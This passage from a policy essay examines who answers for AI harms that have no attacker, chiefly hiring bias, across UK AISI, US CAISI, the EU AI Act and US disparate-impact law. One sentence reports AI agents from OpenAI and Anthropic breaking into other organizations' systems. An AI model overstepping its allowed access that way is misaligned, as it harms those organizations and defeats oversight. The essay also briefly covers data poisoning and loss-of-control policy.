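That passage answers part of an objection from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. On the day of the renaming, the Center's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) complained that the new focus covered only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the airplane. Kyle's letter does cover AI that resists human control, but it is less clear about AI that is simply unreliable. The Center's examples included AI that malfunctions in water systems, power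 grids and financial markets, and Kyle did not say who would look for such faults.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

When Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge as a place for work on bias, it had been closed to new applicants for 14 months. It took applications from 16 October to 13 December 2023, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Open University's *£100k grant for OU’s AI fairness project* reports that it received 75 applications and funded four. The winners shared a little over £465,000. The program ended in March 2025, at most five weeks after Kyle's letter.

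The four projects did useful work, and DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports their findings. One project bears directly on the hiring example. Coefficient Systems generated résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and asked several language models to rank them, 200 times for each job and model. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources job and men for a senior software engineering job. If an auditor had averaged the two jobs, these preferences might have canceled out, much as pooling all the jobs hid gaps at the hiring vendor pymetrics.

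Researchers at King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. In tests on more than 10,000 records, it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. After the researchers redesigned it, its performance was stable across long and short records, and clinicians agreed with it in about 90% of test cases.

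DSIT's conclusion that all four projects had found some bias slightly overstates the results. The Alan Turing Institute's team found no significant difference in how a financial model treated text about richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model performed inconsistently on real news.

Judged by the tests of ownership, the Challenge looked for bias in four places and then stopped. It had no channel for public complaints. King's could repair its model because its researchers could change it, but Coefficient could only publish a testing kit and hope employers would use it. Coefficient's report on commercial screening tools found that many were "black boxes" that outsiders could not examine. Nobody at the Challenge was accountable for biased products elsewhere. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data protection regulator, which advised the winners, have legal powers,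 so the end of the Challenge doesn't by itself leave discrimination without an owner.

### AI assurance

The other recipient, AI assurance, means checking whether an AI system works as it should and telling others the result, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. It is a larger and longer-lived effort than the Challenge. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), DSIT counted more than 500 companies in the British market and proposed to help them grow.

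DSIT considered certifying the methods these companies use, including bias audits, and accrediting the companies themselves, but decided the market was too young for either. It planned instead to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills an auditor needs. The consortium started work in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), more than 15 months after Kyle's letter.

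Most of the money is not for bias. DSIT created an £11 million fund for new ways of checking "high-capability AI systems", which are AISI's subject. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund as working alongside AISI on advanced security risks. In January 2026 the government gave the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the Centre as a central pillar of the fund. If the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. According to techUK, AISI and the laboratory jointly anchor the measurement work. Kyle had moved bias from AISI to the assurance program, part of which AISI now helps to run.

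An assurance firm examining the hiring company's model could find the gap between men and women if the company commissioned the audit, asked about sex discrimination and handed over the data. DSIT acknowledges that companies may refuse to share information for commercial reasons. The rejected women are not the firm's customers and cannot order an audit, and the company can ignore the result unless a law or a client makes it act.

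In his letter, Kyle assured Onwurah that "my Department" was dealing with bias, but in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke that department up. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganization, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy move to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet doesn't mention AI assurance or bias in AI. Assurance probably moved with the rest of AI policy, which the Institute for Government, a think tank, places at the center of government. At the end of July, the OECD still listed the fund that the department was supposed to answer for as active.

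### Whether AISI's work really changed

The government's defense was that AISI had never done much about bias. The department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle saying that AISI's work "won't change" and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, saying that it had focused on security from the start. A spokesperson told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

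That last claim conflicts with DSIT's own 2023 paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "evaluation priorities". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said more carefully that the team's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. If AISI put bias in its plans and then gave it few staff, critics may be right that it broke a promise, and Kyle may also be right that the scientists' daily work hasn't changed.

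Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, made the criticism that has held up best. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as saying it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to address bias outside AISI, and the fate of the Challenge supports his criticism. He also mentioned effects on jobs, inequality and the environment, none of which Kyle's letter discusses. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports a different worry from Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact. He said that if the government stopped asking what data AI companies train on, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves.

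AISI's research since the renaming supports the defense more than these critics might have expected. In 2025 AISI set up the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its researchers ran large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's political views, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* looked at people who use AI for emotional support, who can come to depend on a chatbot without any attacker being involved. These subjects were all on the 2023 list, under loss of control and societal impacts. AISI now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, with no mention of attackers.

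Bias is therefore the clearest loss, while misalignment has gained attention. In October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI would help develop ways to contain such incidents and promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill to address "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later that month the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than 250 times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge spent. The ratio exaggerates the difference in attention, because testing the largest models costs far more than testing résumés, but costs alone would be hard-pressed to explain it.

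AISI still doesn't fully own misalignment, because it can look for the problem only when developers let it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes its access as voluntary and cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. Narayan said AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On incident reporting, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. Any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies.

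### The American institute and its consortium

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept national security as its main work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also check foreign AI systems for backdoors and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

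Besides recommending cuts to NIST's risk framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Politically slanted answers are a kind of bias, though not the unequal treatment of groups in the hiring example. American officials wanted to measure this bias when a rival government might be behind it, as a threat modeler would.

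NIST also runs a consortium of outside organizations that helps it develop ways of testing AI. The Biden administration ordered its creation in 2023, and it started the next year with about 200 partners. In 2026, The National reports, NIST renamed the consortium, from the AI Safety Consortium to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help it carry out President Trump's action plan. Six groups will work on measuring and evaluating AI, and the consortium will continue some of its earlier work. NIST's explanation for dropping "Safety" from the name was mostly about promoting the use of AI and had little to do with attackers.

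### The argument that national security lowers standards

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that is often critical of the industry, worries less about which harms the institutes dropped than about how they will assess those they kept. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, made the case for starting from hazards. When DSIT renamed AISI, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect that it would examine AI for military use, but warned that "under the banner of security" it might approve systems after superficial checks. She wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies they evaluate. The day it renamed AISI, DSIT also announced a partnership between the British government and Anthropic.

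Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, develop the argument from the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, distinguished between estimating a risk, which is a task for experts, and deciding how much of it to accept, which a democracy does through its representatives and regulators. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, or 100 in a city of a million, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. An engineer can reject a reactor that exceeds such a limit.

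Governments have not agreed on a limit of this sort for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and organizations devoted to "AI safety" have filled the gap with their own judgments, which they justify by an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep engineering terms such as "red teaming" but loosen their meanings. A model can then appear to have passed a demanding test that nobody has applied. If armed forces adopt it on that basis, they acquire unreliable software with weaknesses that an enemy can exploit, so the policy damages the security it was meant to protect. Civilians are exposed too, because military standards such as MIL-STD-882, from which Khlaaf took her hazard grades, influence civilian ones.

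This is a serious argument about military AI, but the history it cites suggests that national security alone is unlikely to be the cause. Starr worked during an arms race and supported the use of atomic bombs against Japan, yet the strict limits that Khlaaf and Myers West admire came out of that period. They say AI today lacks a public decision about acceptable risk and enough distance between the people who make that decision and the people who sell the product. A body with "safety" in its name could lack both. Hiring already has a rough limit in the American 0.8 rule of thumb, but neither government asked its AI institute to apply it.

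### What the framing caused and what politics caused

Britain kept misalignment and emotional reliance, which don't involve an attacker, so attacker-centered thinking can't fully explain its choice of subjects. Kyle's own explanation was severity, since he wanted AISI to study "the most serious risks".

His list includes fraud, which usually harms one victim at a time, but leaves out discrimination, which can deny thousands of people a fair chance at a job. Severity doesn't explain that choice very well, and the more obvious difference is that fraud has a perpetrator. The choice is the best evidence in the British documents that the security framing influenced what AISI would study, though a minister may also find it easier to promise action against criminals than to take a side on what counts as bias.

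Political pressure was visible that week. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which emphasized an "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. DSIT's habit of pairing bias with freedom of speech also suggests it was avoiding an argument about censorship. The political cause is plainer in the United States, where the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. The Trump administration set out to remove both diversity and "safety" from documents and names that had nothing to do with attackers.

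The framing had even less to do with Britain's low spending on bias. Sunak's government designed the Fairness Innovation Challenge as a one-time competition and closed it to applicants in December 2023, when AISI was six weeks old and still had "safety" in its name. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, told Axios that the new names might not matter much, since earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". He has a point about bias in Britain. Kyle removed bias from AISI's remit, but AISI had never had the power to fix it, and the program he pointed to was about to end.

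## The EU AI Act's joint rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The British and American institutes can test a model, but they can't make anyone change it. Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, authorities can order a company to correct an AI system or take it off the market. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The Act calls an organization that uses the system in its work the deployer.

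The Act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use. If the company in the hiring example bought its model, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. Article 15 covers both the version with the vengeful contractor and the version with ordinary hiring records, though it covers the contractor case more thoroughly.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first of five paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life, but sets no numbers. Roughly, an accurate system does its job, a robust one keeps doing it when something goes wrong, and a secure one keeps doing it when somebody attacks.

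Accuracy has a wider meaning here than in statistics. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the Commission told the bodies that write technical standards that accuracy means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. It also said that any assessment of accuracy must consider risks to fundamental rights. A vendor therefore can't easily argue that a model is accurate because it faithfully copies past hiring decisions.

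Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not determine whether anyone was developing these benchmarks. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and by which measures, so the hiring company would at least receive some figures from its vendor.

Paragraph 4 covers failures that involve no attacker. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The suggested remedies are backups and fail-safe plans. These would keep the hiring service running through a power cut, but a backup copy of the model would also select 45% of the women.

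The same paragraph contains the article's only mention of bias. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data it learns from next. Suppose a model learns each year from the people it selected the year before, and each round puts women at the same relative disadvantage again. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and then to 0.73. Paragraph 4 addresses that decline but not the original 0.90, which came from decisions people made before the model existed.

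Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist unauthorized third parties who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must be able to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A contractor who has a password to the training folder and corrupts the data is not obviously an "unauthorized third party", but the paragraph explicitly covers data poisoning.

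So the provider must deal with both faults and attacks, and cannot escape responsibility by showing that nobody meant any harm. The European Parliament and Council took the same view in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and lists bias, unpredictable behavior, poor accuracy and attacks by third parties together as risks that the high-risk rules address. The list appears in a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Recitals aren't binding, but as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

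Still, the article covers attacks in more detail than faults. Paragraph 5 lists particular attacks and the stages of a response, much as a threat model would, while paragraph 4 names one particular fault, the feedback loop. A vendor who read only Article 15 would know what to do about the contractor but might do nothing about the ordinary records.

### What the rest of the Act requires for the hiring model

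Other articles fill most of that gap.

| Article | Who must act | What it means for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remainder is acceptable |
| 10, data | Provider | Examine the hiring records for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on it |
| 14, human oversight | Provider and deployer | Make sure that a recruiter can understand, question and override the model's scores |
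| 27, fundamental rights assessment | Some deployers | Usually nothing, if the employer is a private company |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report breaches of fundamental rights law that the model causes |
| 77, rights authorities | Equality bodies and similar agencies | Obtain documents about the model |

Article 10 comes closest to addressing the cause of the gap. It requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The hiring records might meet all three requirements, since they could be a complete and correct account of a company that preferred men, so the separate duty to look for bias matters. The doctored records would violate Article 10 as well as Article 15, so the vendor has reason to catch them whether it thinks about attackers or about data quality.

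Looking for bias can create a legal problem, because EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, health and religion, though not on sex. The European Parliament and Council addressed this with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems, who must look for bias, may use such data to find and correct it if nothing else, including artificial data, would work. They must delete the data afterward. Deployers, such as a hiring company, may now do the same, but the article does not oblige them to.

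Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and avoid trusting them too much. The requirement has the same weakness as OWASP's advice on human approval. A recruiter who checks rejections one at a time won't see the gap, which appears only across many decisions.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, including the risk of discrimination, before they use it. The duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the hiring model would therefore have to assess it, but a supermarket would not.

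Article 73 gives discrimination more weight than any of the security lists do. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious injury and disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report such a breach to the authorities once it has established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. But the provider has nothing to report until someone compares selection rates and concludes that the difference is unlawful.

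Rejected applicants can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain the system's role in a decision about them. But an explanation of one woman's rejection won't show her the figures for other people. An equality body has a better chance of getting those figures. Under the amended Article 77, it can get documents about the model through the market surveillance authority, which must demand them from the vendor or the employer if necessary. If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask for a technical test of the system.

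The vendor formally passes all four tests of ownership. It must look for bias, monitor the system after sale, and correct or withdraw a model that breaks the rules. If it doesn't, it faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower fines for smaller companies. This is strong evidence that, under one law, somebody can own failures both with and without an attacker. It also weakens the claim that security language necessarily pushes out concern about discrimination, since Article 15 puts cybersecurity in the same sentence as accuracy.

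The Act does much less about structural harm. In the example where employers all buy a model that marks down people who are slow at puzzles, each vendor and employer could comply with every article in the table. The vendor assesses its own system, and nothing requires anyone to count the people whom every employer rejects.

The supervising authority also varies. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a large AI company sold a hiring tool built on its own chatbot model, it would report incidents to the AI Office, which would pass them to the national authority. An employer that used the tool but was outside the company's corporate group would still answer to its national authority. A national authority that suspects the tool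 breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Two regulators might therefore be responsible for the same gap between men and women in the tool's results, but unlike the bodies in Britain, each has the power to act on it.

### Who decides how accurate is accurate enough

The Act leaves several difficult choices to the vendor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues applied the accuracy rule to software that detects skin cancer. One app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. In a population of 100,000 people with 200 melanomas, a program that told everyone they were healthy would also be 99.8% accurate, despite missing every melanoma.

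They identify four choices that a formula cannot settle: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the pass mark. Each involves a judgment about whose mistakes matter. Plain accuracy, for example, gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm about a harmless mole.

The hiring vendor faces the same problem. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group would be good at the job. The vendor has two versions of the model, and both reject everyone who would be bad at it.

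| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good male candidates selected | 250 of 500 (50%) | 235 of 500 (47%) |
| Good female candidates selected | 225 of 500 (45%) | 235 of 500 (47%) |
| Overall accuracy | 73.75% | 73.5% |

A vendor that looked only at the bottom row would release the version that favors men. The Act makes this harder to hide, because the vendor's technical documentation must give accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. For version 1, that would be 75% for men and 72.5% for women. A regulator reading the documentation would see the difference, but the Act doesn't specify how large a difference is too large.

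Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect official standards to specify how companies document these choices but leave the choices to the companies. This seems likely, since a pass mark that suits skin cancer software would make no sense for hiring software. Their analysis relies on examples rather than a survey of companies, so it can't show how often vendors choose badly.

### What a system must be robust against

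Robustness is even harder to define. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), another conceptual study, argues that the word means little until someone specifies which part of the system's performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. It compares a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block anything doubtful, even if children lose some good videos. The shop may prefer to accept false alarms so that it misses fewer thieves. Although both systems could receive the same blurry picture, the people testing them would want to know different things.

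For the hiring model, one vendor might test whether overall accuracy holds up when applicants send badly scanned résumés. Another might test whether the gap between men and women stays the same. A model could pass the first test even if the gap doubled, yet both vendors could reasonably claim to have tested robustness.

Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to attacks as well as accidents. Article 15 of the Act covers accidents in one paragraph and attacks in another, so it separates by intent what researchers often study together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that both paragraphs essentially require resilience against disruptions of performance. For example, invisible text in a résumé could be an applicant's trick or left over from a template, and screening software might misread both in the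 same way. A vendor that fixed the misreading would satisfy both paragraphs without having to find out why the text was there.

One argument for the rule's vagueness is that EU product laws usually state the result a manufacturer must achieve and leave the methods to technical standards, which experts can update without a new law. This has worked for lifts and machinery. Tamponi and colleagues accept this approach but want sector-specific standards as well as general ones, and a shared collection of tests that companies can add to. They object that the only robustness standard the EU had adopted when they wrote gave an overview of ways to test neural networks but little help in choosing among them.

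### Studies of what companies would actually have to do

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the high-risk rules into 111 statements. The researchers, some of whom work for the engineering company Siemens, removed statements that weren't obligations on companies, such as permissions and powers of the Commission, which left 87 requirements. Four people with backgrounds in AI independently sorted these into rules that address a risk specific to AI, rules about processes, and rules about documents.

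Only a minority of the 87 requirements directly address a risk specific to AI. Most require procedures or paperwork, such as giving the provider's contact details, so a company could do much of the work of compliance without changing its model. But the count treats every requirement as equal, and the duty to run a risk management system, though procedural, might uncover more bias than several narrower rules. The raters were engineers and researchers, and lawyers might have sorted some of the rules differently.

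Small companies without lawyers may turn to online tools meant to identify which parts of the Act apply to them. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12 that were open to the public, reasonably popular and based on the final law. They tested the eight that use questionnaires on six invented cases, including a provider of résumé-screening software, which produced 48 reports.

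The reports usually gave a risk category and a list of duties, but often didn't establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines who has to do what. Many recommendations repeated the law without saying who should take the next step. Overall, the 12 tools covered the Act's rules on risk categories better than those on data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and the assessment of fundamental rights.

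Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". They tested the tools, not the companies that use them, so it is unknown how many vendors have been misled. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so it does have an audience. Cybersecurity was among the neglected subjects, which matters for the dispute over attackers because it shows that the tools don't favor attacks over bias. They are weak on most of the duties that require technical work, and a small vendor that relied on one might overlook both the contractor and the biased records.

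### Separate standards and separate certificates

The joint rule starts to split into separate requirements when companies try to prove they have followed it. The EU has asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless there is reason to think otherwise.

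CEN and CENELEC have divided Article 15 among several draft standards. One, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, and another covers cybersecurity. Further drafts cover bias management and data quality. A provider would probably give the cybersecurity standard to its security engineers and the accuracy standard to its data scientists. Lin and colleagues recommend this division of labor. It need not leave anything out, because the provider is responsible for both jobs.

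Under Article 42, a system with a certificate from a recognized EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. The Omnibus adds a similar rule for products that meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected devices and software. No such certificate exists for accuracy or robustness. Article 42 also contains a presumption for data that reflect the setting where a system will be used, but data from the right country and industry can still be biased toward men.

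None of these shortcuts excuses a vendor from looking for bias, but they do affect the evidence available to a buyer. Cybersecurity has an established testing and certification industry, so a vendor may be able to show the hiring company a certificate from an outside body. For accuracy and fairness, the vendor can offer its own figures, because the Act lets providers of hiring software assess themselves before they sell it. A personnel manager who saw both might easily give the certificate more weight than it deserves.

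For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the Omnibus requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 where those laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act, including Article 15. That could spare device makers from proving accuracy twice. The provision doesn't apply to hiring software, which has no product law of its own.

### The dates after the Omnibus

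None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, official guidelines or court decisions on what level of accuracy is appropriate.

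The delay covers all of Article 15, so the duty to resist data poisoning is postponed along with the duty to be accurate. Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, is postponed too. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, isn't on the list of postponed rules, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. In effect, vendors of hiring systems have no incidents to report under it before December 2027. The permission to use sensitive data to look for bias already applies, so vendors can start that work early.

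Many systems will stay exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully puts a hiring model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the model's design changes significantly after that date. The vendor can keep selling the same model to new customers. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't address whether retraining the model on a new year's records counts as a design change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could keep using an old model after that, subject only to other laws against discrimination.

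The Omnibus moved faster on one harm that does involve a perpetrator. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers break the ban if their system is meant to make such material, or if that is a foreseeable result and they lack reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they act on purpose. The Omnibus also postponed cybersecurity duties, which is evidence against a general preference for harms with a perpetrator. A ban is also quicker to apply than a duty to reach an "appropriate level" of something when there is no agreed way to measure it.

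### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the Act has also applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models have extra duties to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not explicitly require accuracy or robustness, so it covers them only where a developer identifies a related systemic risk.

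In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how developers can meet these duties. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Only loss of control clearly needs no human attacker. The list looks much like those in the developers' own safety frameworks.

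The Code covers discrimination less strongly. Its first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final list of four does not. Signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example, but they decide for themselves whether such a risk is systemic for their model. If they decide it isn't, the Code's further steps for analyzing and reducing it don't apply. The critics of attacker-centered thinking have a fair point here, although severity and scale also explain why the final list leaves discrimination out, as they did for the developers' frameworks.

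This matters because vendors increasingly build hiring tools on other companies' models. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to design such a tool. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions, then looked for ones the bank's developers couldn't answer without help from the model's maker. The company that builds the hiring tool is responsible for complying, but only the model's maker may have much of the evidence it needs, such as how the model was trained. Punzi and colleagues have not yet measured whether the checklist improves real systems.

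The amended Article 25 is meant to close this gap. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs, and can be fined if it doesn't. But an employer that pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking is using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose, and can itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker then has to help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. If it did, the employer is responsible for a model it cannot inspect or retrain, and can only respond to a biased ranking by no longer using the chatbot.

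## Regulators, courts and company officers who already answer for these harms

The EU AI Act's duties on hiring software don't begin until December 2027, but companies had to answer for unintended harm long before there were AI laws. A carmaker must recall a car with bad brakes even if nobody sabotaged them. An American employer can break the law by using a test that disadvantages women, even if nobody designed it to. People who think other bodies already own these failures rely on laws like these, which give more weight to the harm than to the motive.

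### Laws that apply whether or not anyone meant harm

The leading American case on hiring is Griggs v. Duke Power, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work. The Court held that such requirements were illegal even without a discriminatory motive. Lawyers call this principle disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991.

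A disparate-impact case can have three steps. The applicants first show that a particular hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that it refused to adopt. The women in the hiring example could bring this claim whether the gap came from the contractor's doctored records or the company's ordinary ones.

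The US road safety regulator can order a carmaker to recall a defective car, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused. In 2011 US banking regulators told banks to have independent staff check their financial models, because a wrong or misused model can cause losses even without fraud. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

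This reply is strongest for cars, where a regulator makes the manufacturer pass all four tests. The manufacturer has to watch for defects, takes complaints from drivers, can repair the car, and faces fines if it hides the problem.

When the harm isn't physical injury, the first test is the hardest to pass. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) describes an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm offered Black patients less help. Correcting it would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who got extra support. Hospitals are among the most heavily regulated organizations, but researchers discovered this fault by comparing equally ill patients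 of different races.

### Mobley v. Workday

A major test of disparate impact claims against AI is the lawsuit Derek Mobley filed in February 2023 against Workday, which sells personnel software. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday and got none of them. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he became suspicious when a rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning and wondered who could be reading applications at that hour.

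Mobley sued Workday, the software vendor, although employment law mainly covers employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. The theory matters because only the vendor can retrain the software. If courts accept it, a vendor could be liable for disparities it didn't intend in decisions it says its customers made.

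In June 2026 Lin also let most of the claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. A lawyer on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explained that the plaintiffs had traced the scoring and rejections to Workday's California operations. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin accepted, for now, the argument that the software might disadvantage disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

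The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin provisionally approved a group for the age claims in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify much larger classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says each customer chooses which features to switch on, recruiters decide whom to reject, and most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

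Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair objection to blaming the software for a particular rejection, but a weaker defense of the software itself, because most job applications fail anyway. Finding out whether the features disadvantage a group requires comparing that group's success rate with and without them. But according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it.

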